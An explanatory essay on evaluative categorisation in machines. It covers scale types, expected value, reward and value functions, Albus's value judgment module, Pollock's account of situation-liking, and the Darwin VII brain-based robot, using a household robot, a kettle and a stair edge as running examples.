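# How a machine could rate what it perceives as good or bad

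## What it means for a machine to rate what it perceives

Evaluative categorisation means sorting perceived things by how good or bad they are, rather than by what they are. A machine that recognises a kettle labels it "kettle". If the machine also evaluates the kettle, it gives it a rating, which is a position on a scale from good to bad, such as "moderately bad" or −3. A machine that acts, unlike software that only labels pictures, needs ratings because it has to prefer some outcomes to others before it can choose an action. In *Evaluative Cognition*, the philosopher Pollock finds the same division in every thinking agent, human or artificial: epistemic cognition forms beliefs about the world, while practical cognition evaluates the world as those beliefs represent it, then plans and acts.

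A machine can be good at labelling what it perceives but poor at rating it. In *HomeSafeBench*, Yao, Wen and colleagues (2025) sent vision-language models (systems that take in both images and text) through simulated homes to report hazards such as paper beside a lit stove. They scored the reports by F1, which combines the share of reports that were right with the share of hazards found. The best model scored 34.7 out of 100 and GPT-5.5 scored 30.8, against 98.0 for a human inspector on a sample of 50 tasks. One model, GLM-5V-Turbo, was right in 58.9% of its reports but found only 17.8% of the hazards. Yao and colleagues blame weak recognition of risk, but this is probably only part of the cause, since their data show that GPT-5.5 spent 58% of its actions turning on the spot and so never saw much of the room. The benchmark does not score object naming separately, so the exact size of the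 rating failure is unknown.

### A robot in a hallway

A household robot might see its charging dock, a hot kettle, the edge of a staircase, and a child's drawing on the floor. Most people could probably rank these from best to worst without much thought, even though nobody has specified for whom or for what they are good. Many would say dock, drawing, kettle, stair edge.

The order depends on the standard someone chooses. If only keeping the robot running counts, the dock comes first, the stair edge comes last, and the drawing hardly matters. If a toddler's safety counts most, the kettle may well be the worst of the four. For a person who wants tea, the kettle comes first. The easy ranking used a different standard for each object: battery charge for the dock, affection for the drawing, burns for the kettle, and falls for the stairs. People switch standards like this without noticing. For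 a robot, some person or process has to supply the standard, and philosophers have long disputed whether "good" means anything beyond such standards.

### Kinds of scale

Suppose the robot's designers rate the dock +6, the drawing +2, the kettle −3 and the stair edge −9. They could have recorded less information. The table gives the same four ratings on five kinds of scale.

| Scale | Dock | Drawing | Kettle | Stair edge | What the robot can decide |
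|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | good | good | bad | bad | What to approach and what to avoid |
| Ordered grades | A | B | D | D | Which of two things to prefer, unless they share a grade |
| Ranking | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Which of any two things to prefer |
| Meaningful differences | 75 | 55 | 30 | 0 | Also whether a risk is worth taking |
| Differences and a zero point | +6 | +2 | −3 | −9 | Also whether a thing is better than nothing, and what several things add up to |

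The standard vocabulary for such differences comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, by the psychologist Stevens (1946), which classifies scales by how far one can change the numbers without losing what they record. On a nominal scale the numbers serve only as names, like those on football shirts, so one can swap them freely. "Good" and "bad" are more than names, since good ranks above bad. On an ordinal scale one can make any change that keeps the order, so a ranking of 1, 2, 3, 4 holds as much information as 1, 2, 3, 4000. On an interval scale one can only multiply by a positive constant and add any constant, x′ = ax + b. The 75, 55, 30 and 0 in the table are the designers' numbers multiplied by 5, with 45 added. On a ratio scale one can only multiply by a positive constant, because zero is fixed. Stevens's examples of ratio scales, such as length and weight, never drop below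 zero. Ratings do, but the same rule applies to negative numbers, so −9 is three times as bad as −3.

Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using this typology as a guide to statistical analysis. It still works as a check on how much information a set of ratings contains. It also explains the mistake designers often make when they average grades. Stevens warned that an average of ordinal numbers is wrong to the extent that the gaps between them are unequal, though he conceded that averaging them often gives useful results.

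Ranking outcomes from best to worst is enough when each action has only one possible outcome. It isn't enough when the robot has to choose between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble. *Values*, an introductory text on the theory of agents, gives a simple example in which going left leaves the world as it is and going right leads to either a good outcome or a bad one. Knowing that good is better than neutral, and neutral better than bad, doesn't settle which way to go.

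Suppose the robot in the hallway can either pick up the drawing, a sure +2, or dash along the landing, with a 90% chance of reaching the dock (+6) and a 10% chance of going over the stair edge (−9). The usual rule for such choices, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls the orthodox one, is to prefer the option with the greatest expected value, meaning the average of the outcomes' values weighted by their probabilities. The dash has an expected value of 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−9) = 4.5, so the robot should dash. If a fall is rated −60 instead, the expected value drops to 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−60) = −0.6, and the robot should pick up the drawing. The four objects rank in the same order in both cases, but the decision changes because it depends on how far apart their values are, which a ranking leaves out.

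Friedman's *In Defense of Cardinal Utility* recounts that the economist John Hicks, expanding on an idea of Vilfredo Pareto, showed that an ordering could do everything economists were then doing with numerical utilities. About ten years later, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found that an ordering was not enough for choice under uncertainty.

Pollock points out that people can say they like one thing a lot better than another, or only a little better, which would make no sense if they could only rank things. They don't need exact numbers in their heads to do this. He compares it to seeing without a ruler that one line is about twice as long as another.

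The gamble did not require a zero point. On the shifted scale the dash scores 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 0 = 67.5 against 55 for the drawing, so the dash still scores higher. The robot does need a zero point to compare a thing with nothing. If it has only the numbers 30 for the kettle and 0 for the stair edge, it can work out that the kettle is better, but not that both are worth avoiding, because it can't tell that 45 is the boundary between good and bad. It also needs a zero point to add values. Two drawings are worth +4, less than the dock at +6, but on the shifted scale they total 110 and wrongly beat the dock at 75.

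Adding up values is hard to avoid because a ranking would need a separate place for nearly every combination of things in a household, such as a hot kettle, a wet floor and a visitor. Pollock calculates that with 150 simple features that matter to the agent, the ranking needs at least 2³⁰⁰ entries, more than there are elementary particles in the universe. If the agent instead stores numbers, assumes that they normally add, and counts anything without an entry as zero, it needs about 300. Pollock says this requires a cardinal measure, and notes that the classic method of deriving one from preferences fixes it only up to a linear transformation, which leaves the choice of zero arbitrary. By Stevens's test, Pollock's own scheme needs the stronger scale in the bottom row of the table, because shifting the zero can change how sums compare.

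### Objects, states and actions

Rating objects on their own, as so far, is a simplification, because an object's value depends on the state of the world, meaning the arrangement of things at a given time. A kettle is harmless when it is cold and in a cupboard, useful when it is hot and at the back of the worktop, and dangerous when it is hot and at the front edge with a toddler below. Pollock therefore attaches values to situations. A bowl of ice cream is worth less straight after a dill pickle, and an ice cream cone is worth less on the moon than in the hand. His scheme handles such cases by storing extra ratings for combinations. If a hot kettle is −3 and a child in the kitchen is +4, the sum is +1, which wrongly rates a dangerous situation as good, so the agent stores a separate rating of, say, −20 for the two together, and this overrides the sum.

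Yao and colleagues also built their hazards from human judgments. Annotators marked 136 places in the simulated rooms where some object could become dangerous, and gave 367 objects attributes such as "flammable" or "unsafe for children". A program then paired objects with places, putting a knife on a television stand, for example, or a box at the edge of a shelf. A vision-language model filtered the 3,042 pairings and kept 580 as clearly visible and convincing. Because the annotators decided in advance what could count as dangerous, the safety test's answer key contains their ratings.

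Actions need ratings of their own. Moving the kettle away from the edge is a good thing to do with a bad object, and driving over the drawing is a bad thing to do with a good one. If the robot can rate states and predict what its actions lead to, it can compute the rating of an action as an expected value:

value of action = sum, over the possible resulting states, of (probability of the state given the action) × (rating of the state).

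The robot can't do this calculation from ratings of objects unless it also assumes what will happen to the object. "Kettle, −3" can serve as shorthand for how things usually turn out when a hot kettle is nearby. This shorthand is good enough for a quick decision but wrong in unusual circumstances.

Even when a machine rates something correctly, it can fail to act on the rating. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robots that turn images and instructions into movement, cites tests in which agents perceived a hazard but still failed to plan a long series of actions safely. Errors in perception can also make the rating wrong. *Values* explains that an agent's values ultimately have to refer to its own model of the world, which is a much reduced and often faulty copy. A robot that mistakes a hot kettle for a cold one will give it the rating that would be right for a cold kettle.

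### Reward, value function and valence

Many machines learn their ratings by trial and error, a method known as reinforcement learning. After each step, the system receives a number, called a reward, that indicates how well it has just done. A robot might get +10 for reaching its dock, −9 for a fall and 0 for most other steps. An engineer usually has to write the rule that turns a sensor reading into that number.

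A value function is a learned estimate of the reward that will follow from a state or thing, whereas reward reflects only what has just happened. Moving onto the bare floor next to the dock earns no reward, but that position has a high value because the dock is one step away. Designers usually discount later rewards by a factor, say 0.9 per step. The value of a position is then the next reward plus 0.9 times the value of the position after it. The value is 10 one step from the dock, 9 two steps away, and 8.1 three steps away. Reward and value can also have opposite signs. Suppose the robot earns +1 for vacuuming crumbs off a rug at the top of the stairs, but its next move always ends in a fall, so being on the rug has a value of −9. The value of heading for the rug is 1 + 0.9 × (−9) = −7.1, which makes going for the crumbs bad even though vacuuming them earns a reward. Pollock draws a related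 distinction between intrinsic value, which a thing has in itself, and instrumental value, which it has because it tends to bring about something else.

The choice of zero point can also matter here, but only if the task can end. In a task that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward changes no decision, because it raises the value of every position equally. With a discount factor of 0.9, an extra 5 per step raises each value by 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50. In a task that ends when the work is done, the constant can reverse the behaviour. A robot that gets −1 for every step until the room is tidy does best to finish as quickly as possible. Adding 2 to each reward gives it +1 per step, so it does best never to finish tidying.

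In psychology, valence is the positive or negative quality, of some strength, that a mind attaches to a percept, concept or thought. Researchers also use the term for machines. Valence can consist of more than one number. *Levels of Valence* proposes many micro-valences and one overall macro-valence, which can influence each other over time. In that model, the kettle could have a small positive valence for tea and a larger negative one for burns, and both would help shape an overall feeling. A machine could likewise keep such components separate or merge them at once. Keeping them separate makes it easier for ratings to change with need, as when the dock becomes more attractive because the battery is low.

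### Four questions

Systems that give a machine a good-to-bad scale are built so differently that it helps to ask the same four questions about each.

The system may rate an object, a state, an action, or something less tangible, such as a concept or a sentence.

Pollock complained that researchers working on planning in AI generally assumed that an agent could attach values to states, but did not explain where those values came from. A machine's designer dependence is the extent to which its ratings follow from its makers' choices, such as the choice of +6 for the dock.

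Every system starts with some ratings, called its initial evaluation. Some systems never change these ratings, and others revise them through experience, instruction or reflection.

A robot that rates the drawing too low may throw it away, and one that rates the stair edge too high will go over it, possibly before it has had any chance to learn a better rating.

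## Ratings written by engineers in Albus's control architecture

The most direct way to give a robot ratings is for engineers to write them, or the formulas that produce them. *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence* (Albus, 1991) describes a detailed design of this kind. James Albus, a robotics engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), drew most of the design from the Real-time Control System (RCS), which NIST engineers had been developing since the mid-1970s to run robot arms, factory machines and unmanned vehicles.

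Albus defines an intelligent system as one that acts in ways that make it more likely to reach its goals in an uncertain environment. The ultimate goal and the standard of success come from outside the system. Natural selection sets them for an animal, and designers, programmers and operators usually set them for a machine. An engineer who follows this scheme therefore decides what counts as success before the robot perceives anything.

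### One kettle, four modules

The design has four kinds of module. Sensory processing recognises objects and events by comparing sensor readings with what the system expected. World modelling maintains the system's best estimate of its surroundings and predicts what an action would change. Behaviour generation selects goals, then makes and carries out plans. Value judgment computes what is good or bad, important or trivial, certain or improbable. Albus argues that no machine can be intelligent or autonomous without the value judgment module, because it would have no basis even for turning right rather than left.

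A complete system contains many copies of each module, arranged in levels. In Albus's seven-level example, the lowest level controls individual motors within milliseconds and the highest plans a whole day. Each level covers about ten times as much time and space as the one below, with about a tenth of the detail. Every level has its own value judgment modules, so a household robot would evaluate the swing of its arm in one module and its plans for the afternoon in another.

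When the robot in the hallway points its camera at the hot kettle, sensory processing groups points of light into edges, edges into surfaces, and surfaces into an object. If the object matches a prediction from the world model closely enough, the system recognises it as a kettle. The world model then creates a record for it, which Albus calls an entity frame. The frame lists attributes such as position, movement, size, parts and physical properties, some of them inherited from a general frame for kettles. The value judgment module reads these attributes, computes what the kettle is worth, and sends the results back to be stored in the same frame.

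Albus gives the example of a cow named Bertha, as a visitor to a farm might represent her. The table shows part of her frame next to one invented for the kettle.

| Line in the frame | Bertha | The kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | cow | kettle |
| Position | coordinates on a map of the pasture | coordinates on a map of the hallway |
| Properties | 1,050 lb, black and white, placid, timid | 1.5 kg, steel, 100°C |
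| Attraction (+) or repulsion (−) | 3 | 1 |
| Confidence (+) or fear (−) | −2 | −4 |
| Love (+) or hate (−) | 1 | 0 |

The visitor finds cows moderately attractive, is slightly afraid of them, and has no strong feelings about this one. These three ratings describe the visitor as much as the cow, and a farmer's frame for Bertha would probably contain different ones. The frame mixes facts about an object, such as its weight, with ratings that depend on who is looking.

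### From attributes to a number

Albus lists 17 value variables, with suggestions for computing them, and says the list is far from complete.

| Variables | What the system computes them from |
|---|---|
| Good, bad | All the other positive, or all the other negative, variables in the same frame |
| Pleasure, pain | Signals from parts of the body, or processed information about a situation |
| Success observed, success expected | How far a task met its goals and with what benefit; how far it should do so |
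| Hope, frustration | A predicted future success; an inability to reach a goal |
| Love, hate | How attractive and desirable something seems; pain, anger or humiliation |
| Comfort, fear | The absence of stress, pain or fear, or relief from them; a danger that the system recognises or predicts |
| Joy, despair | An unexpectedly good situation; a prediction of bad situations that the system cannot avoid or end |
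| Happiness | A mixture of rewarding and punishing variables |
| Confidence, uncertainty | The estimated probability of being correct; a lack of confidence |

Albus takes the emotional names from animals, whose emotions he regards as biological estimates of good and bad. In a robot, "fear" is a number that makes the planner avoid something. He also includes priorities, which estimate importance, and drives, which estimate needs such as battery charge.

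A single variable runs from 0 to 10. Opposites can share a scale from −10 to +10. On that scale, 5 is good, 6 is better, −4 is bad, −7 is worse, and 0 is neither. The scale therefore has the zero point needed for adding ratings, but Albus defines no unit that would make a step from 5 to 6 worth as much as a step from 1 to 2.

To compute a rating, he proposes a weighted sum of the inputs, with an extra term for how fast each input is changing:

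rating = sum, over the inputs, of weight × (input + k × rate of change of the input).

Suppose the robot's fear of the kettle has one input, how many degrees the kettle is above a room temperature of 20°C, with a weight of −0.05. At a steady 100°C, the fear rating is 80 × (−0.05) = −4. The kettle also scores +1 for attraction because it makes tea. With equal weights, the two ratings add up to −3, the kettle's rating in the hallway. Once the kettle has cooled to 20°C, its fear rating is 0 and the total rises to +1.

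The constant k sets how much change matters. If k is 20 seconds and the kettle is at 60°C and heating up by half a degree per second, its fear rating is −0.05 × (40 + 20 × 0.5) = −2.5, compared with −2 for a kettle that stays at 60°C. The same term can make relief rewarding, because when k is above zero, a rapid fall in pain or need counts in the robot's favour for as long as the fall lasts.

Albus notes that each individual may have different values, by which he means a different set of weights. For happiness he suggests weights of +1 and −1:

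success − expectation + hope − frustration + love − hate + comfort − fear + joy − despair,

with the same term for change applied to the total. Expectation counts against happiness because a success that falls short of what the system expected is a disappointment. A robot could apparently make itself happier by expecting less. Albus replies that the loss of hope may hurt just as much in the short term, so the trick works only if expectations fall very slowly or were low to begin with. An engineer who told a robot to maximise this sum would still have given it a reason to lower its expectations slowly.

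### How ratings steer attention and planning

The system can attach these variables to objects, people, events, tasks, plans and places. It rates places using maps, where each point has a pointer to the frame of the object covering it and can inherit that object's ratings. These ratings form a layer of values over the map, which the planner can use to steer away from areas with high fear or danger and towards areas with comfort or attraction. Albus suggests planning approach and avoidance on a map that adds up the attracting and repelling values.

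Suppose reaching the dock adds 6 to a route's score and each square of floor the robot crosses subtracts 0.5. The short route is four squares long, and one of them has the stair edge's rating of −9, so the route scores 6 − 2 − 9 = −5. The long route is eight squares with nothing on them and scores 6 − 4 = +2, so the robot correctly takes it.

If the drawing, worth +2, is on one of the squares next to the long route, a route of the same length across that square scores 6 − 4 + 2 = +4. The robot then drives over the drawing because its positive rating raises the route's score. Albus's variables partly solve this problem, since a high love rating can trigger a command to protect an object, while attraction alone only draws the robot closer. But someone has to decide to assign love to the drawing and attraction to the dock.

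Ratings also direct the sensors. A high uncertainty rating on an object can make the robot attend to it and gather more information. If the robot can't tell whether the kettle is hot, it might point a heat sensor at it before passing. A high importance rating can also draw attention to an object, and behaviour generation can request finer processing of whatever matters to the current task.

The modules plan in a loop. Behaviour generation proposes an action or series of actions, the world model predicts the result, and value judgment rates the predicted result. After several proposals, behaviour generation adopts the one with the best rating. Other variables then affect how the robot carries out the plan. If hope is high but confidence is low, the robot pursues the goal cautiously, and if both are high, it can be more aggressive.

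### Where the engineers' choices enter

Engineers choose which variables exist, what feeds into them, the weights, and k. They also influence what counts as an object. Albus says that only a task can determine whether a nose, a face, or a head is an object. The system might treat the kettle and its cord as one object when carrying them and as two when checking for tripping hazards, and it would then rate them differently.

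Albus (1994), in *A Reference Model Architecture for Intelligent Systems Design*, says that a programmer or operator may also assign values directly, without formulas. Priorities typically come from a human commander. A priority on safety may produce cautious tactics, and a priority on aggression may produce an attack. In a factory, the value lines in an object's frame include the money already spent on a part and what the part will be worth when finished.

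Albus's military example shows how much a default rating can matter. Military systems typically label objects as "friend", to defend or assist, or "foe", to attack or avoid. Friendly vehicles carry transponders that make them easy to recognise, and Albus writes that "often, anything else is assumed to be 'foe'". A civilian lorry, or a friendly vehicle with a broken transponder, would therefore get a bad rating even though the system had detected nothing bad about it. The rule also conflicts with Albus's uncertainty variable, which would prompt the system to look again.

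Most of this machinery was still a proposal in the early 1990s. The 1994 report describes four generations of RCS, and value judgment is a separate module only in the fourth, which was then under development. In applications of the third generation, such as manufacturing, the values were often implicit in the planning programs or came from human operators. NIST and others had used RCS, to varying degrees, for machine tools, undersea vehicles, coal mining and mail handling. Those projects are evidence that the overall architecture was useful, but they provide little evidence about whether a robot could run well on 17 value variables.

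### Learned and evolved values

Albus does not think intelligence requires learning, since many animals do well on instinct. In animals, he locates value judgment in the limbic system, a group of brain structures involved in emotion. In simpler species, this system works mainly on smell and taste. The animal should eat, fight, mate with or ignore a thing depending on how it smells. Evolution supplied these ratings, much as an engineer supplies a robot's.

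Albus's design lets ratings change with experience. When something happens, the value judgment module outputs a positive or negative number, and the system strengthens or weakens the connections that were active just before. It also writes the expected reward or punishment into the frames of the objects, actions and places involved. If the robot backs into the kettle and its heat sensor registers damage, the kettle and that spot in the hallway both get worse ratings. The robot learned the kettle's rating from experience, but an engineer decided that heat damage is bad. Some roboticists have built robots whose learning depends on value signals of this kind.

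Learning can also alter the parameters of the value judgment module itself. Since that module supplies the signal that drives learning, a robot's initial ratings would influence how its later ones develop. Albus warns that reward can lead to something like addiction, because it makes an activity more likely, which brings more reward. Fatigue, boredom or satiety can counteract this, but an engineer would need to build those in too. Punishment decreases as the system learns and its errors shrink, but too much can leave the system lethargic.

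### Pollock's objection

A plan can achieve its goal and still be a bad plan. In Pollock's example, a friend offers an agent the ice cream it wants if it eats a dill pickle first. The plan would work, but the agent would get much less out of it than it hoped. Pollock concludes that the value of a plan isn't a function of the values its goals have in isolation. Plans also have side effects, both good and bad. A robot that delivers the child's drawing in a gripper still wet from mopping has achieved its goal, but the drawing is no longer worth +2.

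Pollock's objection, which was not written about Albus, applies to only part of Albus's design. The planning loop rates predicted results, and a good prediction would include the pickle as well as the ice cream. The weakness is in the formula, because in a weighted sum the ice cream adds the same amount whatever the agent ate before it, unless an engineer adds a separate input for "ice cream straight after a pickle". Albus allows this, since his value function can be any mathematical or logical function, but he doesn't explain how engineers would find all the combinations that need such an input. The value map has a worse problem, since it adds up the ratings of objects without predicting what the robot will do to them.

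Pollock argues that an agent needs goals to narrow its search for plans. Some planning programs, known as Markov decision planners, drop goals and rate only complete outcomes. They give every possible state of the world a value and look for the best action in each. Pollock says this is impossible outside very simple settings because there are far too many states, which also makes a complete ranking impossible. An agent can't evaluate plans at random, but it can look for plans that achieve something it values and then check their other effects. Such a plan probably has a positive expected value, unless the drawbacks of carrying it out are too great.

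### How Pollock's agent evaluates

To check a plan, Pollock's agent works out the situations that might result and values each one from its stored ratings and exceptions. When two exceptions overlap, the agent has to avoid counting the shared part twice. Suppose it stores +4 for a toddler being nearby, −20 for a toddler with a hot kettle, and −30 for a toddler with an open stair gate. If all three are present, simply adding the two exceptions gives −50, which counts the toddler's +4 twice. Pollock's rule subtracts one of them:

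−20 + (−30) − 4 = −54.

The agent then works out the plan's expected value, but it also has to consider its other plans. Pollock describes an agent that has planned to visit a friend one afternoon when an important errand comes up. There is time for both, but the visit would be too rushed to enjoy, so the best change is to add the errand and drop the visit in one step. The agent could miss this if it judged each plan separately. Pollock therefore has it compare changes to its whole set of plans with making no change.

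Pollock also asks where the stored ratings come from. He accepts that designers can assign them for a simple agent in a narrow environment. This fits the factories where NIST used RCS, in which a machine needs few concepts beyond parts, tools and due dates. He thinks it doesn't work for an agent that has to cope with the world at large. To make an agent value democracy, designers would first have to give it the concept, which takes a lot of knowledge about the world. He doubts that "mother" would be much easier. Building in all that knowledge would be a huge task, and the agent would break down wherever the world differed from its built-in model, so its ratings have to develop as it learns.

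Pollock looks for the source of ratings by asking what people appeal to when they correct their own values. He describes a woman who longs for foreign travel, goes abroad for years, and says she likes it, but never enjoys a trip. Her feelings while travelling show that both her desire and her general belief that she likes travel were mistaken. Pollock calls this kind of feeling "situation-liking", a satisfaction with one's present circumstances that can be stronger or weaker. He proposes that a machine could have a numerical counterpart.

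On this account, situation-liking measures how fast an agent is gaining value, and the total depends on how long the situation lasts. If the robot loses 1 unit per minute during five minutes of careful driving to its dock and then gains 2 units per minute during half an hour of charging, the trip is worth −5 + 60 = 55. The stored rating for a kind of situation is the average total it can be expected to cause. Pollock corrects for false beliefs by using how much the agent would like its situation if it knew the facts. Without this correction, a battery gauge stuck on "full" could get one of the robot's highest ratings.

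Pollock suggests that situation-liking first rises and falls through built-in responses to bodily states, such as hunger and pain, and to a few simple concepts, such as the shape of a hawk's shadow, which frightens a field mouse. Conditioning would gradually extend these responses to learned concepts. A robot's designers would choose its first responses but would have less control over its later ratings than Albus's engineers have. Pollock admits that it is an open question how designers could use such crude tools to make an agent do what they want.

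### Whether ratings of single objects survive

Pollock rates situations, but "a hot kettle is nearby" is a situation so simple that rating it effectively rates the kettle. Ratings like this remain in his account as default inputs to planning. They help the agent choose goals and estimate the value of a result, but because they have exceptions, they don't determine the value of a plan.

Pollock defends adding values by default because, he argues, a thing has value for the agent by causing some process that makes the agent's situation better or worse. People ordinarily assume that a known process will keep working when other things are present, unless they have a reason to expect interference. If the dock charges the robot when the hallway is empty, it will probably still charge the robot when there is a drawing on the floor. The pickle is an exception because it interferes with enjoying the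 ice cream.

The argument is convincing for the dock and the drawing. It seems weaker for things that are useful only together, such as a kettle, water and tea, so a household robot might need more exceptions than Pollock's estimate of about 300 entries suggests. The default is also risky before the agent has learned an exception. Until someone stores the −20 for a toddler near a hot kettle, the robot rates that situation as slightly good. Learning that rating from experience could require a child to be burned. Pollock expects that artificial agents, like human infants, would need protection and tutoring until they understood enough about causes. Someone would have to keep this robot out of the kitchen or enter the −20 by hand.

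## Robots with built-in value systems, and an experiment against them

A robot can safely learn its ratings from experience if its mistakes are harmless. Darwin VII, a wheeled robot that Jeffrey Krichmar and Gerald Edelman built at the Neurosciences Institute in San Diego, learned which metal blocks were good or bad by picking them up and "tasting" them, and a mistake led to nothing worse than a bad taste. Under Albus's scheme, engineers would have written a rating for each kind of block, or a formula for computing one. Krichmar and Edelman fixed only which tastes were good or bad, and the robot had to learn which sights and sounds went with them.

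In robotics, a value system is the part of an agent that signals when something significant has happened and so directs its learning. The term comes from Edelman's theory of how brains develop. It holds that a brain contains a great variety of circuits, and that value signals strengthen the ones that took part in successful behaviour, much as natural selection favours useful traits. In *"Value Signals" and Adaptation*, Rohde and Di Paolo doubt that a separate part of a machine can judge success for the rest, and they evolved a simulated agent to show what can go wrong.

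### Blocks with a taste

Krichmar and Edelman wanted to learn about brains. Krichmar (2002), in *Machine Psychology*, points out that nobody can observe every level of a living animal's nervous system while the animal behaves, but an experimenter can record all of a simulated one. Darwin VII's simulated nervous system had about 20,000 units and 450,000 connections, and ran on a cluster of computers that exchanged signals with the robot by radio. Each unit represented the average activity of about 100 neurons on a scale from 0 to 1, and the computers updated all the units about five times a second.

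In *Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices*, Edelman (2007) describes the robot's black-walled enclosure, which had 6 cm metal cubes on the floor. Each cube had white stripes or blobs on its black top and emitted a tone when the robot's lamp shone on it. The robot tasted a cube by measuring its electrical conductivity through contacts in its gripper. Striped cubes conducted well, which counted as a good taste, and emitted a 3.9 kHz tone. Cubes with blobs conducted poorly, which counted as a bad taste, and emitted a 3.3 kHz tone.

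Edelman says that the experimenters gave the striped blocks their good taste arbitrarily. They could have made the blobbed blocks conduct well instead, and the robot would have had to learn the opposite. The design did not tie a good taste to any benefit for the robot, such as battery charge, whereas some designers ground a machine's values in staying alive.

The robot drove forward by default, backed away from walls, and closed its gripper on any block that entered it. It also steered towards anything that stood out against the dark background. An untrained Darwin VII therefore approached both kinds of block and picked them up at random.

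### How taste trains sight and hearing

Some of Darwin VII's taste units responded to high conductivity and others to low. Both kinds had fixed connections to the value system and to two motor areas, one for approach and one for avoidance, so a good taste triggered approach and a bad taste triggered avoidance without any learning. The higher visual area and the auditory area were also connected to the value system and the motor areas, but the strength of these connections could change, and at first they were too weak to move the robot.

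When the robot gripped a striped block, its camera was pointing at the stripes, so the visual area produced its usual pattern of activity for stripes. At the same moment, the good taste activated the approach area by reflex, along with the value system. The learning rule strengthened connections between units that were strongly active together, and the value system made these changes larger. After a few striped blocks, the sight of stripes could activate the approach area before the robot had touched anything. Blobs came to activate the avoidance area in the same way, and so did the tones. In an interview for Web of Stories, Edelman compares this kind of training to Pavlov's work with his dog.

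The robot saw three kinds of pattern, because it could hold a striped block with the stripes either horizontal or vertical, but it had only two responses to learn. Its visual units responded differently to horizontal and vertical stripes, but both led to the same taste, so the robot learned to treat them alike. This is a very simple form of evaluative categorisation, since the robot grouped the patterns by taste rather than appearance.

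According to *Design Principles and Constraints Underlying the Construction of BBD*, a brain-based device (Edelman's name for such robots) sorts the signals from its sensors into categories without instruction. When conditions activate its value systems, it then learns how to respond to an object. The claim about categories needs some qualification for Darwin VII, because its designers gave its early visual area units that responded to blobs, short horizontal lines and short vertical lines, which were exactly the features on the blocks. The robot still had to learn which combinations of these features belonged together, but the designers alone decided which tastes counted as good or bad.

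### Whether the value signal carries good and bad

The value system might tell the rest of the simulated brain whether a block was good or bad. It might also only mark the moment as one to learn from. Edelman's supplement to his 2007 article gives the formula for the signal, which settles the question for Darwin VII:

V(d) = 1 + f(d) × [S + V(d − 1) × (d − 1)] / d.

V is the value signal, S is the average activity of the value system, and d counts simulation cycles from 1 to 9 after the value system becomes active. The factor f(d) delays the signal and spreads it out. It stays at 0.1 for the first two cycles, climbs through 0.3 and 0.7 to 1.0 in the fifth and sixth, and then falls back through 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.1 in the ninth.

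The d at the end divides everything in the square brackets. The fraction is therefore a running average, in which the current activity counts once and the previous value of V counts d − 1 times. If S stays at 0.8, the first three cycles give:

- d = 1: V = 1 + 0.1 × (0.8 + 0) / 1 = 1.08
- d = 2: V = 1 + 0.1 × (0.8 + 1.08 × 1) / 2 = 1.094
- d = 3: V = 1 + 0.3 × (0.8 + 1.094 × 2) / 3 = 1.299

The signal keeps rising until the sixth cycle, when it reaches 3.31, about 1.2 seconds after the value system became active. By the ninth cycle it has fallen back to 1.17.

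S and f(d) are never negative, so V never drops below 1, and a bad taste raises it just as a good taste does. Reducing the strength of the activity, S, from 0.8 to 0.2 only lowers the peak from 3.31 to 3.02, because most of the peak comes from the 1 that the formula adds in every cycle. With the formula as printed, V mainly indicates that something significant happened a moment ago.

To update a connection, the simulation multiplies V by a change that depends on how active the connected units are. The connection gets stronger if the receiving unit's activity is above a sliding threshold, and weaker if the unit is only weakly active. A further term pulls each connection back towards its starting strength. Suppose that after a good taste, this calculation gives +0.010 for the connection from stripes to approach and −0.002 for the one from stripes to avoidance. When V is 3.31, the actual changes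 are +0.033 and −0.007, so the value signal makes both changes larger without affecting their direction.

The reflexes determine whether the robot learns to approach or avoid a block. If an engineer swapped the fixed wires, so that a good taste triggered avoidance and a bad taste triggered approach, the value signal would stay the same, but the robot would learn to pick up blobbed blocks and back away from striped ones.

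This helps to explain why researchers describe value systems in two ways. *Visual binding, reentry, and neuronal synchrony in a physically situated brain-based device* (Seth, McKinstry and colleagues) defines them as structures that signal an important cue and change behaviour by influencing how connections learn. That describes the signal V accurately. *Value and reward based learning in neurorobots* (Krichmar and Röhrbein, 2013) adds that a value system is an agent's basic assumption about what is good and bad. This is true of Darwin VII only if "value system" includes the wiring from taste to the motor areas.

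The same institute built other robots with different value signals. Darwin VIII had a built-in preference for a tone and learned to prefer a shape, such as a red diamond, that appeared near the tone's source. *Mobile brain-based device for use in a real world environment* (Seth, McKinstry and colleagues, 2009) explains that each of Darwin VIII's units had a phase, which represented the timing of its activity. The value system strengthened connections to units that were active in time with it and weakened connections to units that were not. The signal's strength was never negative here either.

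Darwin X, by contrast, had a learning signal that could be positive or negative. It searched an enclosure for a patch of reflective paper that its camera couldn't detect but an infrared sensor could at close range. Under the rule Edelman gives, the activity of the value system predicted reward, and the robot learned from errors in the prediction. If the activity was 0.3 shortly before the robot reached the patch, where the reward was 1, the learning signal was 1 − 0.3 = +0.7, which strengthened the connections involved. If the activity fell from 0.5 to 0.3 as the robot moved, the signal was −0.2, which weakened them. Hitting a wall could weaken them too. This value system worked like a value function, since it learned to estimate future reward. Over 16 trials with each of nine simulated brains, the median time to find the patch fell from 532 seconds in the first four trials to 224 seconds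 in the last four.

### A graded quantity behind a two-way choice

Darwin VII's closest equivalent to a rating was the difference in activity between its two motor areas, one for approach and one for avoidance. The robot made an approach or avoidance response only when this difference was greater than 0.3. If a striped block produced activity of 0.6 in the approach area and 0.1 in the avoidance area, the difference was 0.5 and the robot approached. If the activities were 0.4 and 0.25, the difference was 0.15 and the robot made neither response.

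If approach counts as positive and avoidance as negative, the difference can run from −1 to +1, with 0 as neutral. The scale resembles Albus's, which runs from −10 to +10, but Darwin VII made much less use of it. Differences of 0.4 and 0.9 produced the same kind of response. The robot didn't need the exact sizes because it never had to choose between a small certain good and a larger risky one.

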